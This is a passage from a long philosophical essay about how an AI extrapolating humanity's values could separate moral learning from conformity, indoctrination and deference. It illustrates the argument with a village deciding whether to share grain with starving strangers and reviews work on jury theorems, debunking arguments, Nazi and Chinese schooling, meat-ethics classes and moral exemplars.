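It is hard to say how much this bias has shaped real cultures. People conform in some laboratory tasks, and researchers have also tried to infer conformity from how customs spread through whole populations. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* reports simulations in which the S-shaped curve taken as a sign of conformity appeared although nobody was conformist, for example because everyone copied from the same small subgroup. Paul Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations with different assumptions, which they considered more realistic, and the false signal mostly disappeared. The dispute matters less for a modelled population than for history, because the AI could see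 whom each person copied.

### When a majority is good evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for trusting majorities. Suppose 101 villagers vote on whether the strangers have a claim to the grain, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more voters join. If each villager has only a 45% chance of being right, the figure for the majority falls to about 16%, so the theorem can also count against large groups.

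Copying removes the independence that the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model with an opinion leader whom the other voters sometimes copy. Suppose the preacher is the leader and is no wiser than anyone else, and each of the other hundred villagers copies him half the time and otherwise thinks for themselves. His side will then almost always win, so the majority will be right only about 55% of the time, about as often as the preacher alone.

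People's judgments can fail to be independent even when nobody copies anyone, if they grew up with the same ideas or heard the same dishonest witness. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. Roughly, a very large group will be right as often as its members' shared evidence and background favor the right answer, so adding more people with the same blind spot doesn't make it more reliable.

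Growing up together gives each person more evidence, because people tell each other what they have seen, but it also makes their judgments more alike. This affects how much weight CEV should put on coherence. If everyone in the modelled population agrees, the AI needs to determine how many of them would have reached that view separately.

The theorem also requires that the correct answer not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't commit anyone to moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. A society could have constructed its moral standards before the vote, and voters could be right or wrong about them. But if the right answer is whatever the extrapolated population concludes, the population can't be wrong, so its size and its members' independence don't make it more likely to be right.

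### Prestige, success and catchy ideas

People don't copy everyone equally. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish prestige, which people grant freely, from dominance, which rests on fear. Learners defer to a skilled hunter because he then lets them stay close enough to learn from him. They often can't tell which of his habits make him good at hunting, so they copy many of them, and may adopt his opinions about strangers along the way. This bias spreads moral truth only if whatever earns someone prestige also goes with good moral judgment. (Reasons for trusting particular people whom we admire are a separate matter.)

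Copying whoever is most successful has a more specific flaw. A person's success is decent evidence about what benefits that person, but acting morally often means giving something up for someone else's sake. A villager who hoards grain may come through the winter with the healthiest children, and his neighbours may conclude that hoarding is sensible. When people compare groups, the same bias can encourage sharing instead, since a village that shares may avoid feuds and prosper, and its neighbours may then imitate it.

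Ideas can also spread because of their content. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) describes this as a variant gaining ground through its "intrinsic attractiveness". Someone who believes in moral truth can hope that truth helps make an idea attractive, but other qualities do too. The philosopher Shaun Nichols compared a sixteenth-century book of manners by Erasmus with modern etiquette, and found that rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely to have survived. Nichols thinks that rules against harming people have similarly lasted because we find suffering upsetting. That would explain why such rules spread whether or not they are true.

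### The case for suspicion

Sharon Street generalizes this worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has greatly influenced what we value, for example by making us care more about our own children than about other people's. A realist can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were mostly correct. Or she can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. But we don't need that hypothesis to explain our values, since parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring for children was objectively good.

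Arguments like this are called debunking arguments. Street's applies to nearly all our values, but many are narrower. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations discredit egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, while François Jaquet argues that they discredit favouring our own species. Narrow arguments are more useful to an AI filtering influences, because it can use the values they leave unchallenged to correct the others. If every value were suspect, the values used to make corrections would be suspect too.

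Dale and Saad apply these arguments to giving AI systems the right values. If humans turned out to be biased against digital minds only because of how our ancestors cooperated, the AI would have less reason to exclude digital minds' preferences. A more alarming proposal might be to exclude people whose preferences come from discredited beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. In Ana's village, that could mean ignoring everyone who wants to keep the grain, on the grounds that tribal instinct explains their view. Excluding people in this way would be hard to reconcile with extrapolating the values of humanity as a whole.

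Street's own solution is to give up realism and hold that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad doubt that this makes debunking harmless. Suppose that moral truth is what people would accept after full reflection, and Ana believes wasting food is always wrong. If people with full information would drop that belief after learning how it evolved, then the evolutionary facts count against it even on a theory like Street's. People would learn more about themselves under CEV, so many of their values would presumably face this test.

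An AI could also debunk too many values. Dale and Saad imagine one that learns to reject prejudice because of its tribal origins, and goes on to reject the special importance of friends and family, which may have the same origins. They recommend that an AI err towards changing its values too little in response to such arguments, since a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic, whereas people can usually make a missed change later. That is sensible for the AI's own conduct, but it is less clear how cautious the modelled people should be. If they keep every value that nobody has conclusively discredited, they may hardly grow morally.

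### Does history show people finding moral truth?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that debunkers can't explain the historical trend towards liberal values. Over the centuries, societies in many parts of the world have turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. Huemer argues that genes change too slowly to explain this, and that saying culture changed doesn't explain why it changed in the same direction on so many issues. In his view, liberal values spread because they are correct. Some people are better than others at noticing the biases of their time, and when they win a reform, the next generation starts from there.

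In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that the same history fits anti-realism better. One reason for doubt is that the societies didn't converge independently. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it used its navy and diplomacy to press other countries to follow. A hundred countries that abolish slavery under pressure from a few powerful ones are more like the villagers who copy the preacher than like Condorcet's jurors. Their number is therefore weaker evidence that abolition is right, though that doesn't make abolition any less right.

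Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), explain in more detail why people extend their concern to outsiders. They think humans evolved to respond flexibly to their surroundings. Where people face disease, scarcity and violent neighbours, or believe they do, they develop an exclusive morality that treats outsiders as threats. A more inclusive morality can develop where people are safe, have enough to eat, and have institutions that let groups cooperate. Ana's village is deciding about strangers during a famine, when, on this account, people are especially likely to see outsiders as threats.

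This account is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Safety may remove fear and so help people see more clearly what they owe to others, or it may only mean that generosity requires less sacrifice. Either way, the AI partly determines the result by choosing how safe the modelled people are. A population that grows up with plenty will probably be kinder to outsiders than one that grows up poor, and the AI needs some reason to treat the first as the better judge.

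Elizabeth Anderson offers such a reason for a different kind of influence. In her work on the abolition of slavery, she argues that power biases moral thinking, because people who benefit from an arrangement easily persuade themselves that it is just. Argument among the beneficiaries seldom corrects this bias. Correcting it takes what she calls contention, in which people whose claims are ignored press them through petitions, boycotts, strikes or even revolt. We can recognize the bias without first knowing the moral truth, just as we don't need to know who should win a lawsuit to see that neither party should judge it. So we have some reason to favour an influence that counteracts the bias, whatever conclusion it leads to.

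Anderson's account fits the fourth view better than the second, since a strike isn't an attempt to persuade by argument alone. It also means the strangers in the model may need the power to disrupt things as well as the right to speak. But defenders of bad causes have organized boycotts and marches too. Contention is better evidence when it makes people notice something they had an interest in ignoring than when it only shows who can hold out longer.

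### Telling tracking from drift and power

Some evidence could favour one explanation of a moral change over another. If power explains the change, support for the new view should rise and fall with the power of the people who gain from it. Historians have tested this on British abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as the plantations declined in economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that they were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. If Drescher is right, British opinion moved against a major British interest, which is hard to explain by profit, though it doesn't follow that moral truth caused the change.

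Drift, by contrast, should make a society's final view depend on its starting point, because it merely amplifies whatever view is already common. An AI could test for this by running its model of the village once with 60% in favour of sharing and once with 40%. If the two runs end with opposite views, copying probably decided the outcome. If both end with the same view, something stronger than copying is at work, but it could still be a shared bias, such as a fear of strangers that spreads easily from any starting point.

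The AI could test for a shared bias by changing facts that affect what the village owes the strangers. In one run the strangers are starving, and in another they have full barns at home and are lying about it. If the villagers' view is the same in both, it doesn't depend on the strangers' need. We can't test basic moral principles this way, by asking what people would believe if cruelty were good, because those principles presumably don't vary. The test also assumes that need matters, and a villager who thinks the grain belongs to those who grew it could dispute that.

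## Whether moral education can be told from indoctrination

A villager who thinks the grain belongs to those who grew it may have learned this at school, just as Ana, in one version of her story, learned from a year of lessons that food belongs to the hungry. Each might accuse the other's teachers of indoctrination, which is roughly teaching that leaves a person holding a view and closed to reasons against it. A joint extrapolation should presumably discount values people acquired through indoctrination and keep those they acquired through moral education. But the AI would have to tell the two apart without first deciding who has a right to the grain.

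A joint extrapolation can't separate moral education from indoctrination by removing all teaching that doesn't work through reasons, since children need some of that teaching before they can weigh reasons. A two-year-old who bites her brother learns to stop because her parents hold her back, frown at her, and praise her when she is gentle.

### The courtyard of habit

In a 1963 essay, the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters described what he called the paradox of moral education. We want people to act on principles they understand and could criticize. But children can't follow the reasons for a principle in the years that shape them most, so adults have to give them habits instead, and acting from habit looks like the opposite of acting on reasons. Peters answered that children enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

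The idea comes from Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things, much as they become builders by building. He also thought that lectures on ethics are wasted on students whose upbringing hasn't taught them to enjoy and dislike the right things. For example, a girl who hands out the bread every evening starts to notice who has none. When a teacher later asks her why people should share, she has some experience to think about.

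Peters's answer explains why early habits are compatible with reason, but it doesn't distinguish good training from bad. Suppose another village trains its children from the age of seven to despise weakness. Their habits also prepare them to appreciate certain reasons, and as adults they will find arguments for pity silly. They will probably approve of their upbringing too, but the upbringing produced that approval. So the answer works only for habits that leave a child able to question them later, and we need some way to recognize those habits.

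### Four criteria and their counterexamples

1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) sorts theories of indoctrination by what teachers teach, how they teach it, and what results. Other philosophers focus on what the teacher intends. Lopez's *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education* (2013) reviews all four criteria and finds problems with each.

Antony Flew and John Wilson defined indoctrination by what is taught. For Flew, indoctrinators teach ideological doctrines that are false or not known to be true. For Wilson, they teach beliefs that lack publicly acceptable evidence. These accounts explain why nobody calls teaching multiplication indoctrination. But a teacher whose political doctrine is correct and well supported might still get her students to believe it in a way that the evidence plays no part in. Lopez thinks we would rightly call those students indoctrinated.

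Brian Crittenden focused on method, and counted teaching as the bad kind of indoctrination when it passes on a world view in ways that violate the standards of inquiry. Lopez objects by imagining a harmless machine that gives students a perfect and thoughtful understanding of a subject by running electricity through their heads. The students skip all inquiry, but they can criticize what they have learned as well as anyone. It seems that we distrust certain methods because of their usual effects on students, and that we would stop objecting to a method if it no longer had those effects.

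On I. A. Snook's definition, a teacher indoctrinates when she intends her students to believe something regardless of the evidence. John White also prefers a criterion based on intention. R. M. Hare looked at the teacher's ultimate aim, which suits early childhood well because, on his view, parents who insist on obedience now aren't indoctrinating if they want the child to think for herself eventually. But people can indoctrinate without meaning to, as in Beddor's (2023) example of a fervent Marxist who teaches a class on political philosophy.

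Harvey Siegel focused on the outcome of indoctrination: students end up believing uncritically. Beddor describes a student who dogmatically believes that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs after a teacher explains it to him. It would be odd to say that the teacher had indoctrinated him. Lopez adds that if a falling stone hit someone on the head and left him with a fixed belief, he would only seem to have been indoctrinated.

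These last two cases count against Siegel's criterion as an account of what "indoctrination" means, because the word implies that someone did the indoctrinating. But an AI running a joint extrapolation isn't trying to assign blame, so it should judge by the outcome, as it should with manipulation that nobody intended.

A closed mind is harder to describe. Lopez argues that indoctrinated people still reason, but from a starting point that determines what they will accept as evidence. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, someone who is certain that Big Brother always tells the truth, and hears him say that two and two make five, can validly infer that anyone who says "four" is untrustworthy. An AI that looked for indoctrination only in people who refuse to think would miss this person.

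Lopez concludes from this that education always involves some indoctrination, which may do no harm, because it has to shape the values by which students judge what matters. This is a very broad use of the word. But if he is right about how education works, all teaching somewhat limits what people can later take seriously, and the AI has to judge how much each kind of teaching does so.

### Closed minds, justified rules and whole systems

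Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena developed the outcome approach in a 2009 essay, explaining indoctrination as teaching that produces closed-mindedness. A closed-minded person can't or won't give due regard to the reasons against a belief, because she is too attached to its being true. The difficulty is then to say how much regard is due and how much attachment is too much. Most of us wouldn't seriously reconsider whether it is wrong to torture children, however clever the argument, and we don't think our parents indoctrinated us.

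Michael Hand argues in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) that such firmness can be acceptable when there is a sound argument for the moral standard being taught. Teachers may present that standard as settled, but should teach other standards as open questions. He thinks a few standards meet this test, including rules against killing, stealing and lying, and a duty to help people in need. Without shared rules like these, he argues, people would keep coming into conflict because their sympathy for one another is limited and resources are somewhat scarce. In his view, teachers can train children to follow such rules as long as the children come to believe in them because of the argument.

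This is sensible advice for a school, since it lets teachers be firm about stealing and open-minded about eating meat. But it requires somebody to judge which arguments are sound. Even an AI that accepted Hand's whole list would have to decide whether a duty to help people in need covers a camp of strangers during a famine, which is what the villagers disagree about.

Rebecca Taylor still treats closed-mindedness as the outcome of indoctrination, but she doesn't require a single indoctrinator. In her account, people with authority can each contribute to a system that closes minds or keeps them closed. Ana's teacher might be completely fair, but the songs at the harvest festival praise those who guard the grain, the headman mentions strangers only when something is missing, and no stranger's child has ever sat in the classroom. None of these influences would close her mind alone, and nobody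 planned the combination. White replied to Taylor in 2017. According to *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination* (2023), he still thinks that intention is essential and that indoctrinators aim to prevent reflection. White may be right about whom to blame, but Taylor's approach suits a model of people growing up together, where most influences have many sources.

Its drawback is that almost anything can look like part of such a system. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies the idea to a primary classroom with "In God We Trust" on the wall beneath an American flag. The decoration may be meant to make children feel that they belong, but critics can argue that it favours some beliefs over others. To settle the matter, we would need to know how the whole classroom affects the children's ability to consider other views.

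An AI would have to judge the moral content of the lessons to use Flew's, Wilson's or Hand's criterion. It could read the intentions of teachers in the model, but would learn little about their students. It could directly check whether a person treats evidence differently depending on which side it helps, without deciding which morality is right. Suppose a trader whom Ana has always trusted reports that the strangers' children are dying, and she calls him a liar. If she would have believed him had he reported that the strangers had full barns, she may be judging evidence by whether it supports her view about the grain. Some of this difference is reasonable, since anyone should be slower to believe a report that conflicts with much else they know. The check also works better for facts than for moral arguments, where it is unclear how far a good argument ought to move her.

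### Children in Nazi Germany

The best-known case of indoctrination on a national scale is Nazi schooling, which taught racial hatred throughout the curriculum. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered about 5,300 respondents of German ancestry in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 out of 7 on each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

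About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this description, more than twice the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Men born in the 1920s also went through Nazi institutions, but Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical died in the war. The increase was larger in places where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914, so the lessons seem to have worked best on children whose neighbours already held antisemitic views.

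The evidence that schools were responsible is indirect. Nearly every child went through the same schools and the Hitler Youth, so there is no untaught group of the same age to compare them with. Voigtländer and Voth found that the increase was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members, and they infer that schools and youth organizations mattered most. Their inference is plausible, but people born in the 1930s also grew up during war and defeat, and the method can't separate the effects of that from the effects of their lessons.

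In *Taught to hate*, Voigtländer and Voth asked whether indoctrination still shapes people who go on to live in a pluralistic democracy. The people they studied had lived in one for decades (or, in the East, for a few years), and a minority still held the views they had grown up with.

### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced a new high school politics course, one group of provinces at a time, with the stated aim of shaping students' ideology. This textbook reform allows a cleaner comparison, because students who started a year apart in the same province could study different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013. They compared the change between year groups in provinces that had switched books with the change between the same year groups elsewhere, which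 removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of nationwide trends.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of unrestricted democracy. These shifts were around 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. The students' trust in banks, charities and people in general didn't change, so the books hadn't simply made them more trusting. The reform failed in some of its aims. It had no clear effect on students' sense of national identity and, if anything, reduced their concern for the environment.

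The government had also wanted more class discussion and less memorizing, but Cantoni and colleagues found no detectable change in how teachers taught, probably because everyone was still preparing for the same kind of entrance exam. Students' attitudes therefore shifted with the content, while the teaching method stayed roughly the same. Students who used foreign media held somewhat different views, but the new books didn't affect them significantly less than other students.

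Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can indoctrinate students. They also see a "brighter side", because the same results support the hope that schools can teach democratic values. Both conclusions are reasonable, so a change in students' attitudes is little evidence of whether they were indoctrinated. Some of the change may have been ordinary learning, since students with the new textbooks knew more about China's local elections.

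### A class on eating meat

A philosophy discussion should work through reasons if any school lesson does. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether such a discussion changes what students do. They divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. The first group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the second did the same with an article on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on how much meat students bought, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but report eating it at about the same rate. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less.

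Receipts from campus restaurants showed that Schwitzgebel was wrong. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. But all the instructors of the meat classes were vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of an optional film with footage from factory farms, so it wasn't clear that the argument had caused the drop.

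The film was a serious rival explanation, because a picture can change people who learn nothing new from it. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, gives the example of the photographs of Aylan Kurdi, a three-year-old refugee who drowned in 2015. They shifted the European debate about refugees, although the deaths at sea were already well known. Kelters argues that, other things being equal, a moral change is better the more it responds to relevant reasons. (A defender of the photographs could say that they made people appreciate a reason they had known about but hardly felt.)

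*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment, in which only about half of the 730 students were shown the film and the instructors had various diets. The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. However, only 113 students had usable receipts, too few to show whether the film affected what they bought.

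Even a philosophy class can influence students a good deal by means other than argument. The instructors' example seemed to matter. Students agreed more with the case against meat if their instructor had said he or she was vegetarian, and 31% of them pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, compared with 20% when the instructor had admitted to eating meat. But opinions shifted even among students whose instructors ate meat, so the instructors' example can't fully explain the change. In one class, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

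Other studies have found similar changes in behaviour after different lessons. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) describes a British experiment in which students watched a video on the environmental or ethical problems with meat, then chose a free dinner. About 20% of them picked the plant-based meal, and nobody in the control group did.

### A difference in mechanism or in content?

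The three sets of studies involve very different teaching. The Nazi regime silenced its critics and taught children for years, the Chinese students memorized a textbook for an exam, and the Californians spent under an hour discussing both sides of a question. In each case people moved towards what their teachers or textbooks presented, so the results don't establish that the Californians learned something and the others were indoctrinated, though that may well be true.

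Researchers would need to change the content and keep the teaching the same to find a difference in mechanism, as Ana's table does. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assigned no reading in defence of eating meat. They chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree, so they could expect good reasoning to move students in one direction. If an equally polished article defending factory farming had moved students as far the other way, the quality of the argument would seem to matter less than which article the instructor picked. If it had not moved them, that would be some evidence that students were weighing what they read, though they might instead have rejected it because they felt sorry for the animals.

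How long the effect lasts isn't a good guide either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lesson on meat, climate and health led economics students to buy less meat, but the effect faded over the school year. The hatred that German children learned in the 1930s lasted for decades. Years of teaching have a more lasting effect than an hour's lesson, even when what is taught is wrong.

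A better test is whether people keep a taught view when they are free to hear its best critics. The AI could model two versions of Ana's generation, one taught at school that food belongs to the hungry and one taught that it belongs to those who grew it. As adults, both would hear the strongest case for each side from people they trust, and nobody would punish them for changing their minds. If nearly all of them ended up with the same view, the lessons would probably have left them able to reconsider. If each group kept its own view, at least one of the two schools might have left its students unable to reconsider, or this might be a question on which open-minded people can keep disagreeing.

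It isn't enough that a belief survives criticism, because the beliefs of closed-minded people survive it best. So the AI would also need to check whether the adults can state the objections fairly and whether they can still correct a mistake. To test the second, it could have both schools teach the same factual error with the same confidence, such as that the river is poisonous below the mill. Adults who still believe this after watching people drink there unharmed have learned to trust their teachers over what they can see. Those who correct it have passed an easier test than the one about the grain, because they have much less at stake in the belief about the river.

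Even this test requires people to be willing to listen to a critic, and children learn that from adults long before they can understand why it matters. The AI therefore can't be neutral about every early habit. But it has a reason to keep the habit of listening, whoever should get the grain, because without that habit neither group could find out that its teachers were wrong.

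## Learning from moral authorities, exemplars and charismatic speakers

People who have learned to listen still have to choose whom to listen to. Ana might come to favour sharing the grain because an old neighbour she trusts tells her it is right, because she admires a woman who has taken in one of the strangers' children, or because she adores the preacher who calls the strangers kin. In each case she changes her mind partly because of who someone is. An AI that discarded all such changes would lose much of what people learn from each other, but if it kept them all, the most charismatic people in the model would have a great deal of control over everyone's values.

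### Taking someone's word for it

If someone tells you that something is right or wrong, that is moral testimony, and if you believe it because they said so, that is moral deference. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) focuses on testimony offered without supporting reasons. Most of us would trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but feel we should make up our own minds about whether to eat them. Sreenivasan (2023) observes that even philosophers who think we may sometimes accept moral advice agree that there is an objection to overcome.

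Hills argues that deference can give you a true belief, and even knowledge, but not moral understanding. To understand why something is right, you need to be able to follow an explanation of it, explain it in your own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. People develop these abilities mainly through practice. If the neighbour tells Ana only that the village should share its grain, Ana may be right about the grain but not know what to say when the strangers ask for firewood.

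Robert Howell, whose work Hills discusses, raises a worry that matters more for CEV. Someone who takes your word that helping the needy is right may feel no inclination to help them. Deference might then change Ana's opinion about the grain without changing what she cares about, so it wouldn't change her values. Hills replies that people who work out moral truths for themselves may not care much about them either, and that trusting someone could be a first step towards caring.

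Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that deferring to others' moral judgment is often the conscientious thing to do. In one of her examples, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. Because they would benefit if the answer were yes, thinking about it longer might only help them rationalize what they want, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. In other cases, the person asked is better at making a particular distinction, such as the one between a racist joke and a merely tasteless one. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, which takes experience as well as information.

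She thinks the disturbing examples of deference are disturbing for other reasons. One man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. He ought to know already, but since he doesn't, he had better ask. Maria, who has no confidence in herself, leaves every moral decision to her husband, and the trouble is that she has given up deciding anything. Eleanor decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so, although thoughtful people disagree about it. If she had asked a different friend, she might have reached the opposite view.

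Eleanor's case limits how much this defence can help Ana. The villagers disagree about the grain, so even by Sliwa's standards Ana shouldn't rely on her neighbour's word unless she has reason to think he is better placed to judge than those who disagree with him. Sarah McGrath, whom Sliwa quotes, argues that such reasons are hard to find. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we can check someone's moral judgment only by using our own. Sliwa answers that we have no independent check on our own judgment either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer our own judgment to a friend's. That seems correct, but it doesn't tell Ana which of her neighbours to believe.

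McGrath later defended deference as a source of moral knowledge in the 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*. Ceri (2023), in a review also titled *Moral Knowledge*, complains that McGrath doesn't explain how to assess whether a source is reliable.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that moral deference seems wrong because we would be deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than we are. If so, people in the model should have less need to defer, since they would all know more and their knowledge would be more alike. But the couple planning their wedding don't lack knowledge. Thinking faster might just help them find better excuses, and they would still need a friend with no stake in the answer.

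### What deference adds to agreement

Suppose that 60 of 100 villagers want to share the grain. One is a trusted neighbour, 50 took his word for it, and nine thought about it for themselves. The 40 who disagree each reached their view separately. So only ten separate judgments support sharing, against 40 on the other side. The 50 followers may provide some evidence that the neighbour is trustworthy, if each had noticed his good judgment before, but they provide no further evidence about whether to share the grain.

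The 50 people's wishes depend on the neighbour's. If he changed his mind tomorrow, they would presumably change theirs, so an AI that counted every wish equally would be giving him 51 votes. This is an objection to the view that CEV should simply add up sincere wishes, wherever they came from.

Forbidding deference altogether would be worse. The neighbour may remember an earlier famine, when the village turned people away and regretted it for years, and Ana, who wasn't there, would be foolish to ignore him. It would be better to let her trust him at first and then have him explain his reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential. A model can run long enough for such conversations, and for Ana to practise judging cases alongside him if his skill is hard to put into words.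 Once she understands his reasons, the AI can count her judgment as well as his, though they will still share some blind spots.

Harman (2019) suggests in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* that anyone who hears false moral testimony has other evidence against it, which prevents the testimony from justifying a false belief. True testimony could still give people knowledge. She calls this suggestion speculative. If it is right, Ana could be justified in deferring to a neighbour who is right about the grain but not to one who is wrong, even if they seemed equally trustworthy. This account of justification may be correct, but the AI could use it to filter testimony only if it could recognize the contrary evidence without first knowing which neighbour was right.

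### "Persons like that"

Ana could also learn from someone who never tells her what to think. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski bases her moral theory, exemplarism, on our admiration for unusually good people. She starts with gold, which people could talk about long before anyone knew its chemistry. They could point to some and say that gold was stuff like that. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) says that good people are likewise "persons like that", and we might point to Confucius or Francis of Assisi. We then study their lives to find out what makes them good.

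She defines other moral ideas in terms of these exemplars. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, a good outcome is one they aim at, and the right act is the one they would think the reasons favour. We identify exemplars through admiration, which she thinks includes an urge to imitate. For example, she admires Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to the South Pole. She has no wish to go there, but she would like to be the kind of person who could.

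This helps explain how Ana could begin to care about something she doesn't yet value. She may admire the woman who took in the child, even if she can't say why yet, and then try to find out what the woman saw in the strangers that Ana missed.

An exemplar's behaviour can also be evidence about what is wrong. Phillips (2020), in *Moral Knowledge*, another review of McGrath's book, describes her argument for this. You might believe that some behaviour is seriously wrong, and that a certain upright person wouldn't regularly do anything seriously wrong. If you then found out that she regularly did it, you might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong, depending on the details, though you might also think less of her. Ana would face this choice if she thought giving away grain betrayed the village's children, then discovered that the most scrupulous person she knew had been carrying sacks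 of grain to the camp at night.

### Admiring the wrong people

One objection to learning morality from people we admire is that people also admire tyrants. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, points out that admiration for Hitler helped bring about the Second World War and the Holocaust. Zagzebski thinks we should trust only the admiration that survives reflection and other people's criticism. In a review of her book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, published under the same title, Birondo (2017) explains that this reflection means checking an emotion over time against everything else in one's mind. An admirer of Hitler who did this honestly, and noticed that people he trusted saw Hitler as a monster, would have reason to stop admiring him.

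Stueber replies that people mostly trust their own group. A committed Nazi would consult other Nazis, and might not care at all that everyone else was horrified. Zagzebski allows that a community could be so wrong about whom to admire that even its concept of goodness is mistaken. In a note to *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), she imagines people who point to the brutal and greedy when they say "good person", and concludes that they mean something different by "good". But if villagers with different heroes mean different things by "good", they aren't disagreeing about a shared question, and the AI can't look for an answer they would converge on.

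A joint extrapolation could improve on ordinary reflection by making a tyrant's admirers listen to people outside their group, especially those he has harmed. This would probably change the minds of admirers who have been lied to about what he did. It would have less effect on those who know what he did and admire him for it.

The AI would also have to allow for people who resent others for doing good. In experiments that Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez published in 2008, some participants went along with a task that led them to accuse a Black suspect of a crime. They then learned that someone else had refused because the task seemed racist. People who hadn't done the task liked the person who refused, but those who had gone along did not. So if the villagers have already turned strangers away, their dislike of the woman who took in a child may come more from their own guilt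 than from anything wrong with her.

Even a real exemplar may have nothing to teach about the question at hand. Zagzebski's examples include Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector who hid Jews from the Nazis under a Polish city, at first only because they paid him. Socha was very brave, but bravery doesn't make someone an authority on how to divide grain. Stueber similarly doubts that Mother Teresa's charity gave her any special authority on the death penalty. He thinks our basic sense of right and wrong comes from holding one another to account in daily life. Three-year-olds already know that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, and they learn to admire saints only later. He thinks exemplars are useful mainly because they show that very demanding moral action is humanly possible.

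### What admiration does to people

Psychologists call the feeling of being moved by someone else's goodness "elevation". Simone Schnall, Jean Roper and Daniel Fessler tested its effects in *Elevation Leads to Altruistic Behavior* (2010). In one experiment, participants watched an uplifting clip, a comedy clip or a neutral one, and the experimenter then asked for help with a tedious task. Those who had seen the uplifting clip helped for about twice as long as the others. Their feelings of elevation predicted how long they helped, while feelings of amusement or happiness did not.

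This supports Zagzebski's claim that admiration makes people want to be good, and not just to copy a particular act, since the task was unrelated to the clip. But the experiment measured helpfulness shortly afterwards, not a lasting change in values. The researchers had also chosen a good person for the participants to admire. A well-made film about someone who gives his life for a terrible cause might be just as moving.

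Extraordinary moral exemplars may influence people less than attainable ones. Hyemin Han and colleagues (2017) tested this in two studies of voluntary service. In a laboratory experiment, stories about exemplars whom students could realistically match led to more volunteering than stories about unattainable exemplars or stories with no moral content. In middle-school classes, examples of the students' own peers worked better than historical figures. The second study is weaker evidence because it didn't randomly assign individual students, but its result agrees with the first. Both results are consistent with Zagzebski's advice to imitate people who are better than you, but not so much better that you can't see how to become like them.

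This is useful for teachers but awkward for a model of moral growth. Ana might learn more from a neighbour who gives up one meal a week than from a saint who gives away everything, even if the saint is right about what she owes the strangers. How far people's values move would then depend partly on who lives near them, which the AI decides in the model.

### Charisma as a technique

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of charisma in *Economy and Society* (1922) as a quality that leads people to treat someone as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. He deliberately left out whether the person deserves this treatment, so a prophet and a successful fraud can both be charismatic.

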